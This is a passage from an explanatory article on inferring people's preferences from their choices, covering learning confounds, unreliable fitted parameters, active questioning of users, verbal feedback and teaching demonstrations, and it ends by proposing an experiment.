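Whether the order of preferences changes depends on how much the options differ in value. The learning about irrelevant screen positions that Ben-Artzi and colleagues found could reverse only very close preferences, whereas the information bonus in the horizon task could reverse many choices. Judging outcomes against the alternatives had an even larger effect, leading people to prefer a symbol worth less than a third as much as the other.

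Errors of scale matter less when an assistant picks films for one person than when it weighs one person's wishes against another's or decides whether a reward is worth 20 minutes of someone's time. A person's fitted parameters can also change considerably within weeks, and this low reliability makes such comparisons even less trustworthy.

### Evidence that would help

Many of these explanations make different predictions once a person has nothing left to learn. In the opening example, the analyst could tell the person that A pays on 50% of plays and B on 70%, then offer one final choice. Someone who picked A because of two lucky wins, or to find out more about it, should now pick B. If they still choose A, the more likely explanations are habit, disbelief in the stated odds, or a liking for A itself. Asking them to rate both options would help separate these, because habit shouldn't change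 what they say an option is worth.

The analyst can estimate the scale by offering a trade that requires no learning, such as coins for minutes of effort, though people may also differ in how much they dislike effort.

An analyst can also choose questions to ask people instead of waiting for informative behaviour. *CRED* (2026) designs both the questions and the surroundings in which a robot moves. In its study, 25 people compared pairs of robot movements, answering six questions per task, and the researchers measured how well the inferred rewards matched known ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about goals that earlier demonstrations had left unclear, such as whether a robot carrying coffee should avoid a laptop. It also tests whether explaining a question's purpose helps people answer it.

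Participants in that study heard the robot's four goals beforehand. This makes it possible to measure accuracy, but the study tests whether people can communicate a goal they were assigned. Someone who is still finding out what they like may answer even a well-chosen question wrongly.

People's comments can add information that their choices lack. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collected 20 choices from each participant about moral dilemmas or films, along with feedback on the preferences a model had inferred. The feedback improved predictions most when there were few choices, and its advantage disappeared as choices accumulated. But the predictions were tested on the same person's other choices, so a model could score well by learning a habit or bias that affected all of them. A comment on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect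 the two differently. This works only if the person's values stay the same while the bias changes.

People can also deliberately make their preferences easier to infer. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first version 2016) reports two experiments in which people acted differently when teaching a task than when simply doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred more from the deliberate demonstrations, even though it doesn't model teaching. But a person has to know what they want before they can demonstrate it. For someone who doesn't, simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest another approach. When a simulated helper could either act or let the person choose, the best policy it found was to try the options on the person's behalf, then watch what they chose, and only then act on the result.

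A direct test with real people could combine these methods. Participants would learn by trial and error what each option gives them, such as music, snacks or money. Researchers would fit a learner model and a settled-preference model to these early choices, then use each to predict the same people's choices a week later, after they have sampled every option equally often and know what each one gives. A learner model that separates values from learning should predict the later choices better, especially for people whose early luck was misleading.
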